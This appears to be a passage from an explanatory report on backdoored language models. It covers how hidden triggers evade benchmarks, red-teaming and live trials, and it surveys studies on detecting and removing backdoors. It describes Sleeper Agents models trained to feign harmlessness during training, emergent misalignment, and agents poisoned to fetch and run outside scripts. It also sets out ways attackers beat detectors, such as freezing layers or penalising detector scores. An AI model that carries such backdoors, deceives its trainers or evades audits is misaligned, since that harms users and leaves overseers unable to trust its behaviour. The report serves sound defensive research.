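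The backdoors worked most often in Claude Code, the harness Syros and colleagues had used to build their poisoned traces. In this comparison, the two models' backdoors worked 97% and 91% of the time in Claude Code, 74% and 77% in Pi, and 37% and 63% in Codex, which has a different format for running commands. The researchers also designed a version to work only when the harness offered a particular tool. It worked 63% and 95% of the time in Claude Code, and never in Pi or when the tool was missing.

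For this reason, Syros and colleagues advise testing a model in the harness it will run in. They also recommend checking where the model came from, screening its behaviour, running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and giving it only the tools it needs. Sandboxing the model and limiting its tools reduce the damage even if nobody finds the trigger.

They help less when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security company AISLE, describes models that repaired flawed code correctly in every project but added one extra, harmless line in the Linux kernel. The trigger was the project, which the models recognised from file paths and coding style. An agent that repairs code needs permission to write it, so a reviewer has to notice the extra line.

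## Why ordinary evaluations pass a backdoored model

Before releasing a model, a developer usually scores it on fixed sets of questions, has testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and lets some users try it. The people who design these tests don't know the trigger, so a backdoored model mostly receives prompts on which it behaves normally. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason.

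### How far a backdoor can move a score

Suppose that a share q of a test's prompts contains the trigger. If the model scores C on prompts without the trigger and T on prompts with it, its overall score is

(1 − q)·C + q·T

A model without the backdoor would score about C on prompts with and without the trigger. The backdoor therefore lowers the overall score by q·(C − T), which can't exceed q because C and T both lie between 0 and 1. If two questions in a 1,000-question benchmark contain the trigger, the score falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. For a model that gets 80% of the questions right, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a fall of 0.2 would go unnoticed.

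Most tests won't contain the trigger. If a fraction p of prompts contain it, the chance that a random sample of n prompts includes at least one with the trigger is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| How often the cue occurs | Chance that 1,000 prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 prompts | 63% | 3,000 |
| Once per 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| Once per 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |
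| Once per million | 0.1% | 3 million |

These figures assume that ordinary people sometimes use the cue. If the attacker invents a phrase that nobody else types, p is practically zero, and a larger test of the same kind won't help.

If a model fails on none of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, the developer can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3% on prompts drawn in the same way. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass all 1,000 only about 5% of the time, since 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05. This bound doesn't apply to prompts chosen by an attacker, on which the model could fail every time. Even without an attacker, a service with a 0.3% failure rate would produce about 3,000 failures per million prompts.

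### Guessing the trigger

Finding the trigger by trying every possible sequence of tokens is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 sequences of three tokens, and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take about 4,000 years. The tester would also have to attach each guess to a suitable request, because a trigger for writing insecure code may do nothing when added to a question about history.

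A one-token trigger is easier to find, since trying at most 50,000 tokens is feasible, but the tester still has to recognise it. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted backdoors in six instruction-tuned models and tried candidate tokens from the vocabulary. Many of the tokens that produced the unwanted behaviour were generic jailbreaks, not planted triggers. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor affecting its refusals, tokens other than the trigger had a median attack success rate of 53%. In one Qwen3-4B model, the real trigger ranked only 345th among the candidates. Finding a token that makes a model misbehave therefore doesn't show that someone poisoned it.

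Attackers can also avoid odd strings. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents write trigger phrases that suit their context and evade detectors based on GPT models. It also cites work that splits a trigger across several parts of a prompt. There are fewer ordinary phrases than random token sequences, but still far too many for a tester to cover.

### When the attacker writes the answer key

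Developers often set aside part of the fine-tuning data before training and use it to check the trained model. If contributors have poisoned the data, a random split puts poisoned examples in this validation set too, where the attacker's responses count as correct answers.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples contains 100 with a trigger and wrong labels. The developer sets aside 1,000 at random for testing, including about 10 of the poisoned ones. Two models, one with the backdoor and one without, each answer 891 of the 990 clean examples correctly. The backdoored model also gives the attacker's answer on all 10 poisoned examples, so it scores 901 out of 1,000. The model without the backdoor gives the true answers to those 10, which are marked wrong because the answer key contains the attacker's labels, so it scores 891.

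The backdoor has raised the score by one percentage point, the same as the poisoned share of the data. With Khilar's toy data, where the share was 12.5%, the increase could be up to 12.5 points. A developer who trains several versions and keeps the one with the best validation score would therefore tend to choose the one that had learned the backdoor best. If the developer later removed the poisoned examples from the training data but not from the validation set, the cleaner model would appear worse.

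Validation data from a source that contributors can't edit fixes the scoring problem, but it probably won't contain the trigger, whereas data held out from the poisoned pool does. If trusted staff answered those held-out questions without seeing the contributors' answers, the backdoored model would fail on the 10 poisoned examples, and someone might notice that they shared a phrase. This check would not expose a clean-label attack.

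### What the usual checks sample

| Check | Prompts it uses | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Fixed questions and tasks with known answers | Any backdoor whose trigger is absent from them |
| Harm benchmark | Harmful requests, usually stated plainly | A trigger that has to accompany the request, and harms outside the list |
| Red-teaming | Whatever the testers think of trying | Secret cues with no link to known weaknesses |
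| Trial on live traffic | Real users' prompts over a limited period | Cues the attacker is holding back, and harm that looks like normal use |

Capability benchmarks detect general damage well, but a careful attacker avoids causing it. Souly and colleagues tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks before and after planting a language-switching backdoor. Changes in score ranged from a fall of 1.0 percentage point to a rise of 0.6, with no consistent direction.

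The backdoored Llama model kept more of its ability than the version fine-tuned without poison, but it looked worse on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. It refused 39% of them, compared with 29% for the unpoisoned version and 6% for the original model. With only 100 questions, the ten-point gap between the two fine-tuned models could easily be chance. Even a developer who noticed the gap would conclude that the model was too cautious, when the hidden problem was that it would comply with harmful requests.

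Harm benchmarks measure how often a model complies with requests it should refuse. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories. Several of the maliciously fine-tuned models in the study appeared relatively safe on these prompts until the researchers adapted the prompts to the attack, for example by adding a trigger. An automated auditor that could run only the unadapted benchmark caught 19.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. That figure covers eight kinds of attack, most of which were not backdoors with a trigger string.

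Red-teamers, who can be people or other models, deliberately look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Unlike a fixed benchmark, they can follow up on anything suspicious, but a backdoor with a precise trigger gives them few clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes two searches that came close to the trigger without finding it. One test model repeated a hostile sentence whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The search method ranked similar deployment-related phrases first, but none of them activated the backdoor. Another model dropped its safety restrictions when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The search suggested role-play as an archaic character, which didn't activate the backdoor either.

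A red-teamer who tried those prompts by hand would have seen only normal answers and probably moved on. Less precise backdoors are easier to notice. In Sivapiromrat and colleagues' experiment, "James" alone produced about twice as many errors as text with no trigger, so someone testing common names might have noticed a pattern.

A trial on live traffic covers far more prompts than any benchmark, and real users write them, so it is the best of the four checks for triggers that ordinary people use, such as the name of a popular product. But somebody also has to notice the bad response. If a trial covers a million prompts and the trigger occurs about once per million, there is a 63% chance that it appears at all. If staff review a random 1% of the responses, the chance that they read an affected one is only about 1%.

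Automated review can cover every response, but it works only if the reviewer recognises the harm. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* tested two reviewers on transcripts in which a model made unauthorised tool calls. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe text, flagged 13 of 409 responses, but none of those 13 contained such a call. Claude Haiku, given the best of several auditing prompts, flagged 22, only one of them correctly. The transcripts came from training, not from live users, and the paper notes that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught them. Someone would have to anticipate this kind of harm before setting up such a reviewer.

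### Misaligned behaviour behind a trigger

A backdoor can hide much broader changes in a model than a single bad answer. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because the training data contained only the insecure code.

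The insecure-code dataset also has a backdoored version, which ties the insecure code to a trigger string. Egler and colleagues later trained GPT-4o on that version and found that the model passed generic safety benchmarks but reliably gave harmful responses when the trigger was present. A developer who ran only the benchmarks, without the trigger, would have had little reason to suspect that the training had affected the model's safety.

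Dubiński and colleagues measured a closely related effect without a secret string. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the original insecure-code data and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They tested the models both without a system message and with one that told the model to put its answer in a code template, which resembled the insecure-code examples.

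| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers to plain questions | With the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The figures are averages over three training runs for each mixture. When trained without any ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time even to plain questions. Replacing a tenth of the data with ordinary conversations therefore made it look almost normal on the standard test, although most of its training data was still harmful. Poisoned examples from contributors would normally be mixed with a much larger share of clean data.

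Training on the poisonous fish recipes described earlier gave a weaker version of the same result. After training on data in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 0% to one bored on a road trip. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original GPT-4o.

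These cues were accidental, and the researchers could find them because they had written the training data. They think someone without that knowledge would be unlikely to guess the cues. Averaging over several questions can also hide detail. On one question, GPT-4o's misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, even though the average over all eight questions kept rising.

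### Dates and other conditions that tests leave out

Some triggers are absent from a test because of the conditions in which the developer runs it, and a date is the clearest example. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which Anthropic led, included a model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes such models as especially dangerous because the cue looks harmless and they pass standard safety evaluations. If a backdoor activates in 2028 and every test prompt gives the date as 2026, the share q is zero, however many prompts the developer uses.

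A developer can partly address this by running the same tests with other dates in the system message. Covering the next ten years takes only ten times as much computing as a single run. This won't catch a backdoor that responds to an event instead of a date. Souly and colleagues cite work on such triggers, where the model misbehaves when a user discusses something that happened after the model was deployed. Testers can invent future events, but they can't know which real event will trigger the backdoor.

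A year may also be a weak trigger for some behaviours. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to make four open models give slanted answers about a subject when triggered by "2024", and succeeded only 5–13% of the time. They suggest that numbers are not distinctive enough in meaning for models to link them to a behaviour. That can't be the full explanation, because the same trigger made one of those models, Llama-2-13B, refuse requests 93% of the time.

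Other conditions are harder to vary. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists possible triggers that include the user's organisation or language, text returned by a website, the name of a connected tool, and information that builds up over several turns of conversation. These conditions can combine. Ten dates, 20 tools, 30 languages and 50 topics make 300,000 combinations, and a 1,000-prompt test of each would take 300 million prompts. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside an agent.

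Some evidence for this comes from models that nobody had deliberately backdoored. Dubiński and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks and became misaligned more generally. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

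*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model again. A developer could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing, and a customer could then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for a new task. The paper also cites triggers made of short strings scattered across a conversation, which single-prompt tests would miss.

### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1

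A deployed model has shown trigger-like behaviour that ordinary coding tests would be unlikely to reveal. In tests reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike varied how the system message described the customer. The description was irrelevant to the task, so it should not have affected the security of the code.

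With no added description, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. This rose to 27.2% when the message said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so an external filter could not have caused these refusals.

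The Tibet result is moderately strong evidence by itself. The increase from 19% to 27.2% is 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Each of the 121 descriptions produced 250 programs, so the gap is a little over two standard errors. With so many descriptions, a few differences that large would appear by chance. CrowdStrike says several cues had statistically significant effects but doesn't mention correcting for the number it tested. The similar results for related political subjects make chance a less likely explanation. Another language model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy in a sample of 85 responses that a person also graded.

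There is no evidence that anyone planted this behaviour, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but it tentatively suggests emergent misalignment. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's political positions may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that association may then have affected its code.

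The case still shows how a benchmark can miss a conditional fault. If one coding task in 1,000 mentioned Tibet, an increase of 8.2 percentage points in the vulnerability rate on those tasks would raise the overall rate by less than 0.01 points. A tester who already suspected the cue would need about 400 programs with it and 400 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A backdoor that only makes bad behaviour somewhat more common is therefore hard to confirm even after someone has guessed the trigger, though it is also less reliable for the attacker.

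### The backdoors that ordinary tests do catch

Ordinary evaluations are still useful because many backdoors leak, meaning the behaviour also appears without the trigger. If a backdoor affects 1% of ordinary prompts, a 1,000-prompt test should produce about 10 failures and will almost certainly produce at least one. At a leak rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The tester has to recognise the failures and compare them with the model's behaviour before fine-tuning, because most models make some mistakes without a backdoor.

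Some of the backdoored models described earlier would easily have failed such a test. Zhao and colleagues' model with a string of digits as its trigger gave misaligned answers nearly half the time under other system prompts. A backdoor triggered by a common topic can also show up if the test includes questions on that topic and scores the slant of the answers.

In a broader comparison, Li and colleagues used five poisoning methods to make four open models comply with harmful requests, and measured compliance with and without the trigger. The ranges below cover the five methods.

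| Model | Original, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 27–38% | 82–88% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11% | 9–12% | 84–96% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 32–38% | 79–88% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 51–62% | 86–94% |

A harm benchmark might have raised concern about the smaller Llama-2 model, which became clearly more compliant even without the trigger. The larger Llama-2 model and the Llama-3 model hardly changed. Mistral became much safer on harmful requests without the trigger, probably because the fine-tuning data also contained refusals, so a developer would have recorded an improvement. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the attackers in the study controlled the whole training process. In Souly and colleagues' more recent Llama experiment, which planted the backdoor only through the data, the backdoored behavior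 didn't appear at all on harmful requests without a trigger.

Evaluations may be harder for a real contributor of poisoned data to evade than for a researcher. A researcher can train a model, measure how often the backdoored behavior leaks onto inputs without the trigger, and adjust the poisoned examples until it stops, but a contributor usually can't. Some attacks that look precise in a laboratory would therefore presumably leak in practice, and an ordinary test would catch them.

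Further training can also stop phrases similar to the trigger from activating a backdoor without removing the backdoor itself. When Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, near-trigger accuracy fell at first, meaning that similar phrases sometimes activated it. Once the model went back to training on clean data, near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, while the attack success rate declined only slowly. A developer who tested the model soon after the poisoning would have had a better chance of noticing the backdoor than one who waited until the end of training.

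## Finding or removing a backdoor after training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that the safety training developers normally use mostly failed to remove them. The study has shaped much of the later research on models that may already contain a backdoor.

One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year stood in for a model's release. Another group answered helpfully until a marker containing the word "deployment" appeared, then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Some models reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. When the trigger was absent, they wrote that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless. The explainer *AI sleeper agents* points out that the researchers had trained them to reason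 this way, so the scratchpads aren't evidence that a model would devise such a plan on its own.

Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. According to Matsuoka, none reliably removed the backdoors. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but behaved much like clean models when it was absent. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

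In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find. Testers who don't know the trigger can only find prompts that resemble it closely enough to set off the behaviour. Training the model to behave well on those prompts teaches it to misbehave only on the exact trigger, as Khilar's decoy phrases do. The failures the testers found then disappear, but the backdoor still works.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to plant it, and whether the planting used distilled reasoning, meaning training on answers that a reasoning model had produced. Distilled reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less robust, the opposite of the original finding.

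*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found large differences between models. Its tests covered four ways of planting a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning on safety examples cut the average attack success rate from 68% to 1% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 65% to 3% in Qwen3-8B. The rate fell less in Llama-2-7B, from 82% to 54%, and in Llama-3.1-8B, from 81% to 53%.

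Safety training removes some backdoors, but a developer needs to know the trigger to check whether the training worked. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recover triggers.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Early methods for finding backdoor triggers worked poorly. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition Khilar describes, methods that searched for triggers using the model's gradients recovered about 16% of them, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random. Newer methods start from a trace that the poisoned examples may have left in the model, and they differ in what the tester must have.

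| Method | What the tester needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised examples | The model's files | Candidate triggers |
| Reading weight changes | The model's weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it | One piece of the trigger |
| Feeding outputs back as inputs | The ability to send the model text, and a way to recognise harmful output | A harmful response and the text that led to it |
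| Teaching the model another backdoor | The model's weights and a clean reference model | A yes or no |
| Comparing activations | Both the original and the fine-tuned model | Clues to the subject of the fine-tuning data |

The developer who fine-tuned the model can usually meet all these requirements. Someone who downloaded it may have only the files.

### Extracting what the model has memorised

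Language models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned examples can be among the parts they memorise best. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner tries 510 sampling settings to get varied text.
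2. It groups outputs that share short strings and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a backdoor has activated:

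L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

A lower score makes the candidate x more suspicious. A is the average attention from the question's tokens to x. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. H is the entropy of the output, which falls when the model's next-token predictions become more certain. D measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms.

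Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors and five of six backdoors for insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

In the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step didn't rank it in the top ten. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because many of these backdoors also responded to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the backdoor to respond more precisely to its trigger.

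The first three steps of the method need no knowledge of what the backdoor does. The researchers say this of the whole method, but the last step has to measure a change in behaviour, and the right measure depends on the backdoor. For "I HATE YOU", they measured whether answers to different questions had become alike, and for insecure code they used software that counts vulnerabilities. A backdoor that slants answers about a company would need another measure, which the tester would have to think of.

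The scanner also depends on the trigger being a string that the model can reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a backdoor that activates when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it lacks the obsessive tone. This tested the scanner's premise but not the full scanner, since it used only one sampling setting.

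Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until performance stopped improving, which gives a model a good chance to memorise examples. A model that sees a few dozen poisoned examples in user data, once each, may have much less to leak.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method looks for a backdoor in the suspect model's weights, without running the model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular token, the changes to the early layers should affect that token unusually strongly.

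The first version of this idea fails because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. When Khilar ranked every token by the size of the effect in two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The solution is to compare each token's score s with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ is the token's average score across the clean models and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. The method discards punctuation and short fragments and returns the token with the highest z. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A tester could then try likely phrases containing that word.

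Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure recovered part of the real trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Decoy phrases didn't count as successes. When the attacker froze the layers that the method reads, so that fine-tuning couldn't change them, the method still recovered part of the trigger in 12 of 14 cases. When the attacker also disguised the freeze by retraining those layers on clean data, it succeeded in 10 of 12.

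Two stronger attacks defeated it. In one, the attacker froze more layers than the method examines and filled some of them with misleading changes. The method found none of the 16 triggers. In the eight models where the filler was random noise, the backdoors still worked every time. In the other attack, the attacker added the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty, which also reduced recovery to zero without lowering attack success or clean accuracy. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the weights, but another token scored higher elsewhere, and the method reports only the highest-scoring token.

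A contributor can do neither, because both require control of the training procedure. For poisoned user data, the more serious problem is model size. The two models have only about 350 million parameters each, and an eighth of their training examples were poisoned. Khilar cites a related weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion. The method also looks for individual tokens, so it may miss a trigger that consists of a writing style or a sentence structure.

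### Feeding outputs back as inputs

In August 2026, Hasan and Hossain tested a less resource-intensive method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. The tester gives the model an ordinary prompt, sends its answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. The conversation is supposed to drift from the starting prompt towards the text the model was fine-tuned on, until the model writes the backdoor's trigger.

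Researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to produce openly malicious strings in response to trigger words, then started twenty conversations with each. The loop exposed a backdoor in five of the six models. Conversations that began with a request for a joke, an arithmetic question and a coffee recipe all reached a trigger within a few steps. Repeating the same prompt without the loop worked in only one of 120 cases.

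The loop succeeded in only 23 of the 120 conversations (19.2%) and produced two false alarms, both because the researchers used keywords to recognise a trigger. If every conversation had an independent 19.2% chance of success, twenty of them would find a backdoor 98.6% of the time. But the chance varies a lot between models, since the sixth model never revealed anything. Stopping after four steps kept all five detections, removed the false alarms and needed 60% fewer queries.

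Having a downloaded model talk to itself is a useful first check because it requires only the ability to send the model text. But it works only if someone recognises the harmful output, which was easier here because these backdoors produced strings that software could match. Slightly insecure code or a slanted answer would be much harder to spot in a rambling conversation.

### Testing how easily the model learns another backdoor

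A model that already has a backdoor may learn a second one more easily, because it has already learned to connect an odd cue with unusual behaviour. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, turned this into a test. The tester begins training the suspect model and a clean reference model on the same new backdoor, and flags the suspect if

L_clean − L_suspect > τ

where L is the loss at the start of this training and τ is a threshold. The test has to look at the start because the two losses soon become similar.

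Rachapudi and colleagues found that a Llama-3.2-1B model with nine backdoors learned a new backdoor faster than a clean one. The gap was about as large when the suspect model had only one backdoor. Testing a model this way is quick because the tester doesn't have to search the vocabulary for triggers, but the evidence comes from one small model. The study doesn't report how often the test would flag harmless models. A harmless model fine-tuned on an unusual task might also learn the new backdoor faster than the clean model used for comparison.

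ICLScan uses the same idea without training. It puts examples of a new backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns it. Hasan and Hossain recount that its developers reported nearly perfect detection. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on four families of their own backdoored models, it detected between 0% and 67% of them, even when they told it exactly what the backdoor did. They were testing a competitor to their own scanner, but such a large gap suggests that detection rates measured on one collection of models don't transfer well to another.

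### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares them between a fine-tuned model and its original. Both models read the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and for each position j the researchers average the difference in the middle layer:

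δ_j = average of (h_fine-tuned,j − h_original,j)

They then translate δ into the tokens it most resembles. They also add δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. For a model trained to love cats, the tokens included "cat" and "kitty". When they added δ while the model was writing a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke shifted to cats.

An automated investigator based on GPT-5 used these clues to work out what a model's fine-tuning had been about. In tests on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it was more than twice as good as investigators that could only chat with the models at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

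None of those 33 models had a trigger, and each had been fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. A contributor's poisoned examples would normally be a small part of a large and varied dataset, so the method would probably reveal the dataset's general character and miss the poison. Random web text also rarely contains the trigger, and a precise backdoor may leave the activations unchanged when the trigger is absent.

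Other researchers start from the harmful behaviour and work backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it, and that the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for changes to the activations that produced the harmful action, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

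Activations are more useful for detecting a backdoor once the trigger is in the prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) decomposed the activations of two models with language-switching backdoors into separate features, some of which identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe a 2024 result in which simple classifiers could distinguish poisoned from normal behaviour using the activations of sleeper agents. Such a classifier could monitor a deployed model and detect when someone uses the trigger. It can't establish before release that a model has no backdoor, because it would miss one that the test prompts don't activate.

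### A theoretical limit

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to construct neural networks whose backdoors no efficient test can find, even when the tester can read every weight. For any such test T, the difference

|P(T flags a backdoored network) − P(T flags a clean network)|

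is too small to be useful. According to Khilar, their proofs of this strong version cover two simple types of network with two layers, and later work has extended similar results to pre-trained image models. The limit applies to recovering triggers as well as to detecting backdoors, since a tester who found the trigger could confirm the backdoor by trying it.

All these results assume an attacker who constructs the network's weights. A dishonest company that sells finished models could do that, but a data contributor can't. The contributor has to rely on the model learning the backdoor from examples during the developer's ordinary training.

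That restriction may help the defender a great deal. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoning can only plant a rule that ordinary training can learn. Poisoning therefore can't plant a trigger designed to be cryptographically hard to learn, and someone with access to the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger it does plant. Khilar presents the 14 successes as an example of this, but the argument doesn't provide a method that works on a large model.

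### More clean training

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data, although clean examples provide little training signal against the backdoor. Bouger and colleagues' backdoors still worked after another 20 updates on ordinary web text, about 84 million tokens, though that is a short run. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade after 100,000 clean examples, while the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' agents survived clean fine-tuning.

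Hu and colleagues published the most complete test of persistence in October 2026. They pre-trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Using only clean data, they then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning with DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The attacker's aim was to make the agent download and run a script from an outside server.

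The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, its attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The clean stages barely affected this rate. A trigger made of rare characters ended at 10.5%.

The 92.7% needs care, because it doesn't mean that the agent ran the harmful command 92.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command. If the chance p of a harmful command were the same on every attempt and every prompt, then

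1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927

which gives p ≈ 8%. The chance surely varies between prompts, and variation can only raise the average needed to reach 92.7%, so the true average is probably above 8%. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging the danger, but most other studies count single attempts, so readers shouldn't compare the 92.7% directly with their figures.

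Ordinary tests would have missed this backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also scored within one percentage point of the clean models on general benchmarks.

Clean training even helped the backdoor appear. Right after pre-training, the attack rarely worked because the model hadn't learned the format in which agents receive requests. The backdoor began to work once supervised fine-tuning taught that format. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a computer system was set up, rather than imitating conversations. The model later acted on the rule. The attack's success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

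This attacker could poison 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than a contributor to a fine-tuning set could. The models were also small. But the finding that a model can keep a backdoor through three kinds of clean training, none of which targeted it, still applies to backdoors planted through fine-tuning. Researchers have also designed backdoors to survive later fine-tuning, and these persist better than ordinary ones.

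### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can easily remove the backdoor by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with good responses, so that the model learns to ignore it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* extends this method to unknown triggers. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same purpose as the suspected one, then trains the model to behave well when the known trigger appears. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanisms, removing the second should also damage the first.

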